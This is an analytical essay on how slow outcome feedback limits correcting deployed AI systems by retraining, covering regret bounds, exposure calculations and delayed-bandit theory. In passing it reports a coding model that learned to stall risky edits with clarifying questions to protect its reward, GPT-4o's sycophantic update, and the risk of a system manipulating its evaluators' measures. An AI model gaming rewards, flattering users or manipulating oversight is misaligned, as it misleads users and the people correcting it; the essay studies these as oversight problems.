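# Delayed feedback as a limit on correcting AI systems by retraining

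## What is online correction, and what does it assume about time?

Online correction means improving an AI system while people are already using it. The developer collects data on the system's decisions, retrains the system on that data, puts the new version into use and repeats. A system trained on past examples will eventually meet a situation that those examples did not cover. The developer does not have to foresee every such situation if they can see what goes wrong and train the error away before it does much harm.

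How well online correction works depends on how long it takes to see what went wrong. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code within seconds. A company that enters a new market on an AI system's advice may need two years to find out whether the advice was good. A government that changes a public policy, or a laboratory that picks a research direction, may need longer. In the meantime, the system keeps giving the same kind of advice. The *outcome delay* is the time between a decision and when someone can observe its result.

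### One cycle from start to finish

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they determine its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in a given situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs this kind of training on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle for Composer, the company's coding model. Composer edits a customer's code, and the customer keeps the edit, removes it or writes back to complain. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions into rewards, and a training run uses the rewards to compute new weights.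 Cursor then tests the new version for anything that has got worse and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours. In Cursor's own comparison, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are small, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Cursor can do this because its users react quickly. Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action, gets it almost at once. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and describes using the record of which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor already expects feedback to slow for Composer as it takes on longer tasks, with users coming back every few hours or less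 often.

The reward can also come from explicit judgments. In *learning from human feedback*, people score or compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the system towards behaviour with a high predicted score. People can give these judgments early or late. Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on the technique, gave an example in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose an AI system writes an email to a friend for him. He might rate the email when he reads it, wait for the friend's reply and rate the exchange, or look back after three years and judge how much the system's choices had helped the friendship. To rate the email immediately, he has to predict how well it will work, and a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know that better than he does. Waiting three years gives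 him hindsight, but it also gives the system more room to manipulate the measures he relies on.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) suggests how much the cycle depends on real outcomes. In its experiment, a very small language model worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A judge picked out the attempts that looked successful, the model trained on them overnight, and each morning it was tested on tasks it had never practised. With a judge that saw the true outcome, the average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average rose to 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. On another benchmark, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. When a judge selected attempts based on the customers' reactions, 80% of those it accepted were failures for which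 the customers had thanked the agent. Most of what the model learned in the shop was to complete a purchase, so the scores may not carry over to larger systems. But even in this easy case, the model needed the true outcome on the same day to hold its gains reliably.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In 2021, Christiano made the best-known case for relying on this cycle. He called a setting *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that the only thing that counts is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a *high-stakes* setting, serious loss can occur before correction takes effect.

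Suppose the stakes are low and the reward captures well enough what people want. The system meets an unfamiliar kind of case and handles it badly for a while, until the developer adds those cases to the training data and the behaviour changes. Each bad decision does little harm, so the whole period of adjustment does too. Nobody has to anticipate the tricky cases, because the system trains on them as they come up.

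The condition is demanding because it requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. Christiano wanted to set aside the problem of sudden catastrophe and work on finding a good reward. He did not claim that the real world meets the condition, and he told Filan that deployed systems would almost certainly be able to fail too fast for a guarantee about averages to help.

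His formal version uses *regret*, which is a learner's total loss minus that of a comparison strategy, usually the best fixed action in hindsight. Here the comparison is an aligned model, meaning one that is trying to do what people want. The goal is to keep the system's total utility within O(ρk√T) of that model's.

- ρ (rho) bounds the harm of one decision. It is the largest possible gap in expected utility between two outputs at the same step, on the assumption that the system behaves in an aligned way ever after.
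- k is the latency, which he counted in time steps. The developer can train on all data up to step t before the system has to decide at step t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

When T grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √T grows only from 100 to 1,000, so the permitted loss per decision shrinks as the system runs longer.

The argument for expecting this bound starts from utilities that assume aligned behaviour after each step, so the value remaining after the system's actual choice equals the value of an aligned choice at the next step. Total regret is therefore the sum of the gaps in utility between what the system chose and what an aligned model would have chosen, and retraining works to reduce those gaps. If the loss function is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the aligned model stays fixed, standard results in learning theory supply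 a bound of this form. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them Christiano relied on the heuristic that where training fails to find the best weights, it should hold back an aligned model as much as a misaligned one. He also worked through only the case k = 1 and wrote that he thought larger values were "basically the same". For decisions with slow results, I would be least willing to trust that step if it were the only support, but the goal as he wrote it does at least make the disadvantage of a larger k explicit.

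The product ρk is the system's *exposure*, the total damage it can do before the first retraining takes effect. If exposure is a large share of everything at stake, the bound permits a ruinous loss in the first k decisions, which good average performance afterward cannot undo. A long latency weakens the bound even when no single decision is dangerous. Each decision loses at most ρ, so total loss over T decisions can never exceed ρT. With its constant set to one, the bound ρk√T falls below that ceiling only once T exceeds k². For a system that makes one decision a day, this takes 49 days if the latency is 7 days and about 365 years if the latency is 365 days. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound, but with a 365-day latency it would offer no reassurance over any period that matters to a user.

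### What the latency is made of

Christiano's k is counted from the point when the developer has data to train on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also describes k as the latency before retraining, and its bound assumes "a perfect training objective". A perfect objective would score each decision as soon as the system made it. *Outcome-based training*, which rewards a system according to the observed results of its actions, cannot score a decision until those results are observed.

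Someone then has to notice that a result is bad and work out why. Cursor's Composer model, for example, at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it did not write. More retraining on the same reward would have made the habit worse. Jackson and colleagues report that staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The *retraining delay*, the time between having usable feedback and deploying a model trained on it, begins only after this kind of diagnosis.

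For a decision that the developer can judge only by its result, the effective latency is therefore a sum:

effective k = outcome delay + time to notice and diagnose + retraining delay

If the result of a business recommendation appears after 365 days, diagnosing the error takes 30 days, and retraining takes 7, the correction arrives after 402 days. Cutting retraining to five hours reduces the total to about 395 days. Running the stages in parallel does not remove the delay either. A company can release a new version every afternoon, but today's version cannot reflect the results of last month's recommendations because those results have not appeared yet.

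*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of late feedback separately from the effect of slow training. Its motivating example is recovery after surgery, where doctors need weeks of checks before they can label a case as a recovery or a complication, and by then new patients may follow a different pattern. In the experiments, image classifiers processed a changing stream of images while the correct labels arrived some steps late. On one large dataset, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% with labels 100 steps late, and a delay of only 10 steps caused about half of that loss. Extra computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

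Retraining on old labelled pictures that resembled the newest unlabelled ones was a partial remedy. On a set of landmark images with a delay of 10 steps, it recovered the whole loss. On the large dataset at 100 steps it recovered 16%, and on yearbook portraits, where people's appearance had changed over the decades, almost nothing. These were small classifiers, but the pattern makes sense for larger systems too, because old results can stand in for missing ones when the new cases resemble the old. A company entering an unfamiliar market has few similar past cases to draw on.

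### Doing well in expectation

Christiano recognized that his argument needed utilities nobody can compute. He noted that the best decision may depend on hard empirical facts for which feedback arrives only years later. He therefore weakened the requirement so that the system should do as well as an aligned model *in subjective expectation*, meaning as judged by someone with the knowledge available at the time. It need not do as well in every possible course of events. He thought this left the basic picture unchanged.

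It does keep k short, since an evaluator can state an expectation today. Buhl and colleagues sketch a system along these lines for AI research inside a company. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is true or a next action is right, a simulated human judge decides, and the developer retrains the model on those verdicts every k steps without waiting to see where the research leads. (They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.)

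The guarantee about results is lost. Christiano had discussed a similar weakening of the standard in an earlier essay, *Towards formalizing universality*, about whether people could trust one reasoning system to be better informed than another. He conceded that believing a plan to trick the system will fail is not as good as knowing it will, and that bad things may still happen. He thought the weaker standard was good enough because it removes the particular reason people had for expecting harm. The conclusion also depends on who is judging. In his example, Google's engineers may believe that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs may disagree.

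The retreat seems reasonable for Christiano's purpose, which was to isolate a research problem. But it matters a good deal to a developer who counts on online correction as a safeguard, because the system's mistakes are now corrected according to somebody's opinion of them. Random errors in that opinion should average out over training, as Buhl and colleagues point out, but systematic errors do not. An evaluator who wrongly expects a line of research to succeed will reward every proposal that leans towards it, and each round of retraining will produce more such proposals until the results come in.

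## When does slow feedback make small decisions high-stakes?

Most companies can absorb a bad recommendation that costs them $50. Whether they can absorb a system that makes such recommendations all day depends on how long the mistake goes uncorrected. Christiano's ρk measures exposure by the worst harm one decision can do. A business can more easily estimate the average, which gives a practical version of the same calculation:

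exposure = decisions per day × average avoidable loss per decision × days until correction

The avoidable loss is the loss from the system's choice minus the loss from the choice a corrected system would have made. The days until correction are the whole wait, including diagnosis and retraining.

Suppose a retailer's AI system makes 1,000 pricing decisions a day, and a flaw in it costs an average of $50 per decision. The retailer loses $50,000 a day. If correction takes 3 days, the total loss is $150,000. If it takes 540 days, or about 18 months, the total is $27 million, even though the average loss per decision is still $50.

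The longest feedback delay a company can survive is the total loss it could survive divided by its daily loss. A retailer that loses $50,000 a day and could survive losing $5 million can wait 100 days. If feedback takes longer than that, the setting is high-stakes for this retailer, even though no single price matters to it. A chain with the same daily loss that could survive losing $500 million could wait about 27 years.

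Losses can also continue after the first bad result arrives. Suppose the whole 540 days is outcome delay. When the results of the first day's 1,000 decisions arrive, the retailer has made about 539,000 more whose results it has not seen. It can switch the system off then, but it will still bear any losses from those decisions.

### Why the total can be worse than the sum

The multiplication treats the average loss as known and steady. That loss is much less predictable when copies of one model make the decisions, because the copies share weights and tend to make the same mistake in the same kind of case.

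Take 540,000 decisions, and let each turn out $50 better or $50 worse than expected, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel. The standard deviation of the total, which measures how far it typically lands from its expected value, is $50 × √540,000, or about $37,000. If every error goes the same way, the total is off by $27 million. For cases in between, with N decisions, a standard deviation of σ for each one and a correlation of r between any two errors, the formula is:

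standard deviation of the total = σ√(N[1 + (N − 1)r])

A correlation of 0.01 between errors gives about $2.7 million, more than 70 times the figure for independent errors. Nobody would notice a correlation this weak by looking at a handful of cases.

Later decisions also build on earlier ones. A company that picks the wrong product on an AI system's advice then hires staff for it, signs supply contracts and asks the system how to advertise it. Each of these choices may make sense given the product and still add to the loss. In the pricing example, a steady loss is $1.5 million every 30 days. If that monthly loss instead grows by 5% a month, the total after 18 months is about $42 million, and at 10% it is about $68 million. Growth at these rates would make almost no difference over a three-day delay.

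Retraining changes the system's future recommendations, but it cannot reverse some commitments, such as selling a factory or breaking up a research team. In those cases the loss continues after the correction, so the exposure figure is too low.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a similar problem for whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). He argued that by the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

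Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air. Later the harm was obvious, but the car was hard to change because so many other technologies had come to depend on it.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that the two problems can overlap, because change had become expensive before British officials agreed that it was needed. The Lawther Report of 1980 endorsed the view that lead from petrol was not a significant health issue, according to Sutton's history of the fuel. In February 1982 the transport secretary, David Howell, told Parliament that lead-free petrol would require heavy investment in redesigned engines and raise crude oil use by an estimated 5% (Hansard 1982).

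A deployed AI system can become harder to change by the time slow feedback arrives. Its developer can alter it most easily in the first week, before any of that feedback exists. If the results take 18 months, customers may have built their procedures around the system's advice by then.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake would do little damage, and people could discover the mistake and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts for new technologies. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so developers should keep some easily corrected options among those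 they pursue.

The record since 1980 supports a weaker form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulators have often caught up with pollution because a new technology can do harm through a familiar mechanism. Regulators did not need to understand a new engine to know what its exhaust would do. The article counts this as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs before regulators catch up. The equivalent for AI advice would be a new model working on a familiar kind of decision, such as consumer lending, where the lender already knows how losses develop. When a model proposes an unfamiliar business strategy, people have much less experience to help them predict what could go wrong.

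With slow feedback, people cannot discover a mistake quickly, so limiting the harm depends entirely on Collingridge's other conditions. A long delay does little harm when the decisions are few and their losses are small, independent and reversible. Suppose a town library asks an AI system to choose the theme of its monthly display, and a dull theme costs it $20 worth of borrowing. Over a 540-day delay, the system chooses 18 themes. The library can wait for its annual figures because it loses at most $360 and each new display replaces the last. If one system chose the books that every library in the country bought, the same delay would matter much more.

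### A flaw that OpenAI corrected within days

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how much fast feedback helps. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

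OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts, gives the timetable. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

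Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model based on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

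The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company erred by giving too much weight to short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

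About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update probably affected a very large number of conversations even in five days. The short delay limited the exposure. It was short because people could recognize flattery in the reply itself, without waiting to see how the advice turned out, and because OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. If the update had given equally bad advice in a sensible tone, there might have been little to notice by Sunday. The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

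### Decisions with slower results

The delay for a hiring policy depends on how the employer judges its staff. An employer that takes three months to fill its posts and assesses people at their first annual review must wait about 15 months before it knows much about how well the people it chose perform. If it cares about who becomes a good manager, it must wait several years.

A decision about product strategy can draw some reactions at once, while the useful lessons come much later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users objected that they needed more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI (2026) says that it learned more about people's everyday use of GPT-4o afterwards, and it set the final retirement for 13 February 2026. Settling this choice about which models to offer took six months, even though OpenAI's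 customers were unusually vocal.

Research programmes can take decades. Croy quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who predicted in 1979 that computer-assisted courses would have the qualities of a Socratic dialogue by 2020 or shortly afterward. This was an ambitious goal, and many projects report useful results much sooner. But someone choosing between research directions in 1979 could not have waited for the outcome before deciding.

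The effects of public policy often take years to appear, even when the mechanism is well understood. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls. An adviser who wanted to learn from comparing the two figures had to wait six years for the second.

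### Models that retire before their results arrive

Companies now replace AI models faster than many of these results appear. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *Goodbye GPT-5.5* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives the removal date as 14 October 2026. A ChatGPT user who took the model's advice on launch day and had to wait 540 days for the result would see it in October 2027, a year after the model's removal.

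Models stay available longer in the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the older o3 have API shutdown dates, but GPT-5.5 does not. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its API. The table uses the announced retirement dates and, for API models, the date in the version name.

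| Model and service | Start date | Retirement date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the API | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| GPT-5 in the API | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| o3 in the API | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 604 |

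Of these, only o3 in the API stays in service for more than 540 days. The pattern looks likely to continue. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI has also scheduled GPT-5.6 for retirement and is already rolling out its replacement, GPT-6.2.

Replacing a model does not necessarily correct its errors. A successor trained on similar data with a similar reward may repeat the error, and the exposure then keeps growing. If the successor happens to lack the flaw, the losses stop without anyone learning why.

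Late feedback on a retired model is still useful, because a record of the situation, the advice and the result is evidence about the world whichever model gave the advice. If a discount lost money in a certain kind of shop, the developer can train the successor on that fact. The developer can also test whether the successor makes the same recommendations in the old cases, and can change how it tests every later model, as OpenAI did when it began adding checks for sycophancy to its release process after the GPT-4o rollback.

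Old records are less informative about errors that only the new model makes, since it may recommend things its predecessor never tried. Retiring the old model also makes it harder to study. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative work, though it has committed to preserving the weights. Customers can also lose corrections they made by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on their own data. TecAdmin notes that fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's retiring models stop working on the same day as the originals. Customers can keep their data but have to repeat the training on another model.

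### Human institutions also wait for results

Governments and companies made decisions with slow results long before they had AI advice, and they managed without daily retraining. They also shared errors, such as the use of leaded petrol, which continued for about a century despite a campaign against it that lasted almost as long. A large exposure does not prove that people would do better, because the calculation compares a flawed system with a corrected one. A retailer that loses $27 million to its AI system's mistakes might have lost more if its managers had made the decisions.

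The delay is not new, but a widely used model lets one error affect many more decisions. A thousand managers running a thousand companies will make many different mistakes. Some will reject the fashionable strategy, and the others can compare their own results with theirs. If all thousand take advice from the same model, their errors are likely to be more correlated, and fewer of them will have tried anything else. The size of that increase in correlation has to be measured, but the earlier formula shows that even a small increase matters across hundreds of thousands of decisions.

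Scale also helps with correction. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, and no government could change the habits of its whole civil service that fast. But OpenAI could do this only because it already knew what was wrong. When the evidence takes 540 days to arrive, every copy can keep making the same mistake until then.

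## How much does delay cost in learning theory?

Multiplying a daily loss by the length of the delay assumes that a system repeats its mistake until a correction arrives. Learning theorists have worked out how much a learner loses to delay even if it makes the best possible use of every result. When each result arrives d rounds late, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of d, much more slowly than Christiano's bound, which grows in proportion to the delay. But the proofs rest on assumptions that often don't hold for business and public-policy decisions.

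### The bandit problem

Most of this work uses the *multi-armed bandit*, a model named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K actions and incurs a loss between 0 and ρ. Regret here compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

How much delay hurts a learner depends partly on what the learner observes. With *full information*, it eventually learns the loss each action would have produced in a given round, just as an investor can look up the price of shares she did not buy. With *bandit feedback*, it learns only the loss of the action it took, just as a company that enters one market never finds out what it would have earned in another.

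How the losses are generated also matters. *Stochastic* losses are drawn independently in each round from a fixed probability distribution for each action. *Adversarial* losses can follow any sequence, including one chosen to make learning hard. Most of the proofs assume that the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the losses cannot react to what the learner does.

Without delay, the best achievable worst-case regret against adversarial losses is about ρ√T with full information and ρ√(KT) with bandit feedback. As is usual in this field, these formulas leave out constant factors and most logarithms. The delay d is the number of rounds before a decision can use an earlier result, so d = 1 is the ordinary case. This matches the way Christiano counted k. (Several of the papers start from zero and write d + 1 instead.)

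### Why the cost grows with the square root

Suppose a company makes one decision a day, and each result arrives just in time for the decision a week later. The company could run seven separate learners, one for each day of the week. The Monday learner always has last Monday's result before it has to choose again, so it faces no delay. It makes T/7 decisions and has a regret of about ρ√(T/7). For a delay of d rounds, the company needs d learners, and their regrets add up to:

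d × ρ√(T/d) = ρ√(dT)

This sum is at least as large as the company's regret, because it compares each learner with the best action for its own day of the week, and no single action for the whole week can do better than the best action for each day.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Suppose the losses change only once every d rounds. The first result from each block of d rounds becomes usable only after the block is over, so the learner has to make all d choices without any information about that block's losses, as if it were making one choice with losses d times as large. There are T/d such blocks, so the regret is again about d × ρ√(T/d), or ρ√(dT).

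Suppose a company has two suppliers, and a coin toss at the start of each year decides which one will cost it an extra ρ a day that year. The company learns each result a year later. Whatever it does, it can expect to pay the extra on half the days, or 1,825ρ over ten years. One supplier will probably have been the better choice in more than half of the years, and always using that one would have cost about 1,376ρ on average. The expected regret is the difference, about 449ρ. If the coin were tossed every morning and the company learned the result that evening, the expected regret would be about 24ρ, smaller by a factor close to √365. The company could not have avoided the regret in either case, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The regret measures only how much the company would have saved by knowing in advance which supplier would turn out better over the ten years.

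Weinberger and Ordentlich showed in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002) that, with full information and finite sets of actions and observations, splitting the rounds among separate learners minimizes the worst-case regret.

The effect of delay under bandit feedback took longer to establish. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended the separate-learner method to this setting but could not extend the lower bound, because a bandit learner can try different actions in a block of identical rounds and later learn the results of several, so the block gives it more information than one round would.

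*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) derives a lower bound on regret by comparing the problem with two easier ones. A bandit learner with delayed feedback cannot do better than one with immediate feedback, whose regret is about ρ√(KT), or one with the same delay but full information, whose regret is about ρ√(dT). Its regret is therefore at least the larger of the two, which is of the same order as ρ√((K + d)T).

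Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also found an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. It uses a single learner for all the rounds, which keeps a weight for each action, chooses at random in proportion to the weights, and reduces an action's weight when its losses come in. Because the weights could change a lot before a result arrives, the algorithm adjusts them in small steps. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d in one round, or by more than a factor of about 2.7 over d rounds.

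Sharing the results lowers the bound considerably. With ten actions, a 365-day delay and ten years of daily decisions, the bound for separate learners is ρ√(dKT), or 3,650ρ, which is the most the company could lose. Each of the 365 learners makes only ten decisions in that time, enough to try every action once. The single learner's bound is about 1,170ρ. A delay much shorter than the number of actions barely raises the single learner's bound. With 100 actions, a delay of 10 rounds raises it by only about 5%.

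### When the world stays the same

With stochastic losses, an old result is as informative as a new one because both come from the same distribution. Joulani and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that stores the results for each action in a separate queue and feeds them to a learner designed for immediate feedback. If that learner selects an action whose queue is empty, the algorithm repeats it until a result arrives.

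For each action, the extra regret is at most the gap between that action and the best one, multiplied by the largest number of its results outstanding at once. Suppose one of two actions is worse than the other by 0.1ρ a day, and results take a year. The delay then adds at most about 36ρ, whether the company continues for ten years or a hundred. Joulani and colleagues call this effect additive. For adversarial losses, they found that delay instead multiplies the undelayed learner's regret bound, by √d if that bound grows as √T.

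A company rarely knows which of these conditions it is in. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that matches the known lower bounds for both, up to logarithmic factors. It starts by treating the losses as stochastic and tries actions that look clearly worse only occasionally, in case they have improved. If the results drift too far from what a fixed distribution would produce, it switches to an algorithm for adversarial losses.

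An earlier attempt, *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022), had a much weaker guarantee for stochastic losses. One of its terms divides the delay by the gap between actions, so the bound becomes large when two actions are nearly equal, even though a wrong choice then adds the least loss. In the example with a gap of 0.1ρ, this term is about 5,300ρ. Schlisselberg and colleagues reduce the delay term to the average gap times the number of missing results, or about 18ρ. Their algorithm still cannot detect a change in conditions until results from the new conditions arrive.

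### Irregular and anonymous feedback

Real delays vary. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, replace the fixed delay with D, the sum of the delays over all rounds. Their regret bound is of the order:

ρ√(KT) + ρ√(D log K)

The algorithm does not need T or D in advance. In each round, it counts the results that have not yet arrived and makes smaller adjustments as that count grows.

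A refined version limits the effect of a few very late results. It stops counting a result as outstanding once the wait passes a threshold, and that round then adds at most ρ to the bound. Suppose a company's first 50 daily decisions take nearly ten years to resolve and all later ones resolve immediately. The 50 late results would add about 427ρ if counted in full, but they add only about 50ρ with the refinement. A company can therefore tolerate some decisions whose results it may not see for a decade, provided most results come quickly.

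The results may also arrive mixed together. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that sees only the total reward arriving in each round, much as a company might see this month's revenue without knowing which past decisions produced it. Their algorithm repeats one action for a long stretch, so that most of the reward arriving comes from that action. It ignores observations from a transition period between phases and gradually drops the actions that do worse.

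If the rewards are stochastic and the expected delay is known, delay still only adds a term to the regret. But the strongest version of this result requires that no delay exceed √(T/K) rounds. With two actions and ten years of daily decisions, that limit is about 42 days. For the limit to reach 365 days would take 730 years of daily decisions. The version without this limit multiplies the delay term by log T, which brings it to about 6,000ρ over the ten years, well above the maximum possible loss. The known guarantees for adversarial losses are even weaker. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm for anonymous feedback whose regret grows as T^(2/3), which is faster than √T.

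### Ten years of daily decisions

The table compares the square-root form with Christiano's linear form, ρk√T, for ten years of daily decisions. It ignores constants and sets d equal to k. The company cannot lose more than 3,650ρ over those ten years.

| Delay in days | Square-root form, ρ√(dT) | Share of the maximum loss | Linear form, ρk√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60ρ | 2% | 60ρ |
| 7 | 160ρ | 4% | 423ρ |
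| 30 | 331ρ | 9% | 1,812ρ |
| 365 | 1,154ρ | 32% | about 22,000ρ |

The two forms agree at k = 1, the only case that Christiano worked through. Zimmert and Seldin's analysis suggests how a linear term could arise. For a fixed delay, the part of their bound that depends on the delay is roughly:

(log K)/η + ηdT

η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the learner reacts to each result, and the losses are in units of ρ. The first term is large when η is small, because the learner adapts slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner reacts too strongly to out-of-date results. If the learner keeps the η that would suit a delay of one round, √(log K/T), the second term becomes d√(T log K), which grows linearly with d. If it reduces η to √(log K/(dT)), both terms equal √(dT log K).

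The linear bound applies when a learner reacts to year-old results as strongly as it would to yesterday's. Dividing the learning rate by √d, where d is the delay, lowers this to the square-root bound. This partly answers the worry about long delays, because with a 365-day delay the square-root bound falls below the maximum possible loss after one year, while the linear bound takes about 365 years.

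The constants offset some of this improvement. With constants included, Zimmert and Seldin's upper bound is 4√(KT) + √(8D log K) in units of ρ. For ten years with a 365-day delay, that is about 3,000ρ with two actions. With three actions it exceeds 3,650ρ, the most regret possible over that period, so it guarantees nothing. Actual regret may be far lower, but the bound would give a company little proof of that in advance.

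Even without the constants, the average regret per decision is ρ√(d/T). To reduce this to a tenth of ρ, the learner needs 100d rounds, where d is the delay. That takes less than two years if feedback arrives a week late, and a century if it arrives a year late.

Making more decisions each day does not shorten this time. If a retailer makes 1,000 similar pricing decisions a day, both T and the delay measured in decisions are 1,000 times larger, so their ratio stays the same. Likewise, the upper bound that Li and colleagues prove for a system serving many users at once grows in proportion to the number of users. With stochastic losses, many simultaneous decisions help the retailer identify the best price, but only once the first results arrive.

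### When one loss is too large

All these figures are in units of ρ, so they are useful only if someone can put a limit on the loss from one decision. If one decision can bankrupt the company, ρ is the value of the whole company, and a regret of 1,154ρ is no guarantee.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that most research on safe exploration deals with recoverable errors. It proves impossibility results for settings where one action can cause irreparable harm, and offers a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T if the input distribution stays fixed.

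*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets a stricter target, aiming for total regret, not just average regret, to shrink to zero when the learner can ask a mentor for help. Average regret can fall to zero while the total keeps growing, and the total matters if a single failure could be catastrophic. This approach protects people only as well as the mentor's own choices would. If no mentor is almost always safe, the paper suggests that it may be better not to use AI for the task.

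This kind of guarantee depends less on late results because the mentor can advise before the action. But a mentor judging a new business strategy may have to wait for the results too.

### When feedback never arrives

Zimmert and Seldin's proof assumes that every result has arrived by the end of the final round. A company with a 365-day delay never reaches that point while it keeps operating, because it is always waiting for the results of the last year's decisions. This affects the calculation only slightly, but results that never arrive are a more serious problem. For example, if a research programme loses its funding, people may never learn whether its approach would have worked.

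If this happens rarely, the learner can ignore those rounds and lose at most ρ on each. If it happens for most decisions, the bound approaches the maximum possible loss. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) reports that earlier attempts to handle unlimited delays either made strong assumptions or reached weak bounds. Its own algorithm converges in the long run for stochastic problems, but a company can't work out from this how much it will lose in the first ten years.

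The reasons for a delay also matter. The queue algorithm of Joulani and colleagues requires delays that do not depend on the outcomes. If successful products show a profit in six months while failures take three years to close, the early results will make the average product look better than it is.

### When the best action keeps changing

Regret against the best fixed action can also be low when the learner is performing badly. Suppose a company has two advertising strategies. Every 30 days, a coin toss determines which one will lose ρ a day for the next 30 days, while the other loses nothing. If feedback takes a year to arrive, it describes conditions that have ended and doesn't help the company predict the current ones. The company can expect to lose 1,825ρ over ten years, however it chooses between the strategies.

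If the company got feedback every evening, it could repeat whatever worked the day before. It would be at risk only on the first day of each period and would lose about 61ρ in total. A learner that kept up perfectly would lose nothing. Yet with annual feedback, the company's expected regret against the best *fixed* strategy is only about 130ρ, because neither fixed strategy does well over ten years of coin tosses.

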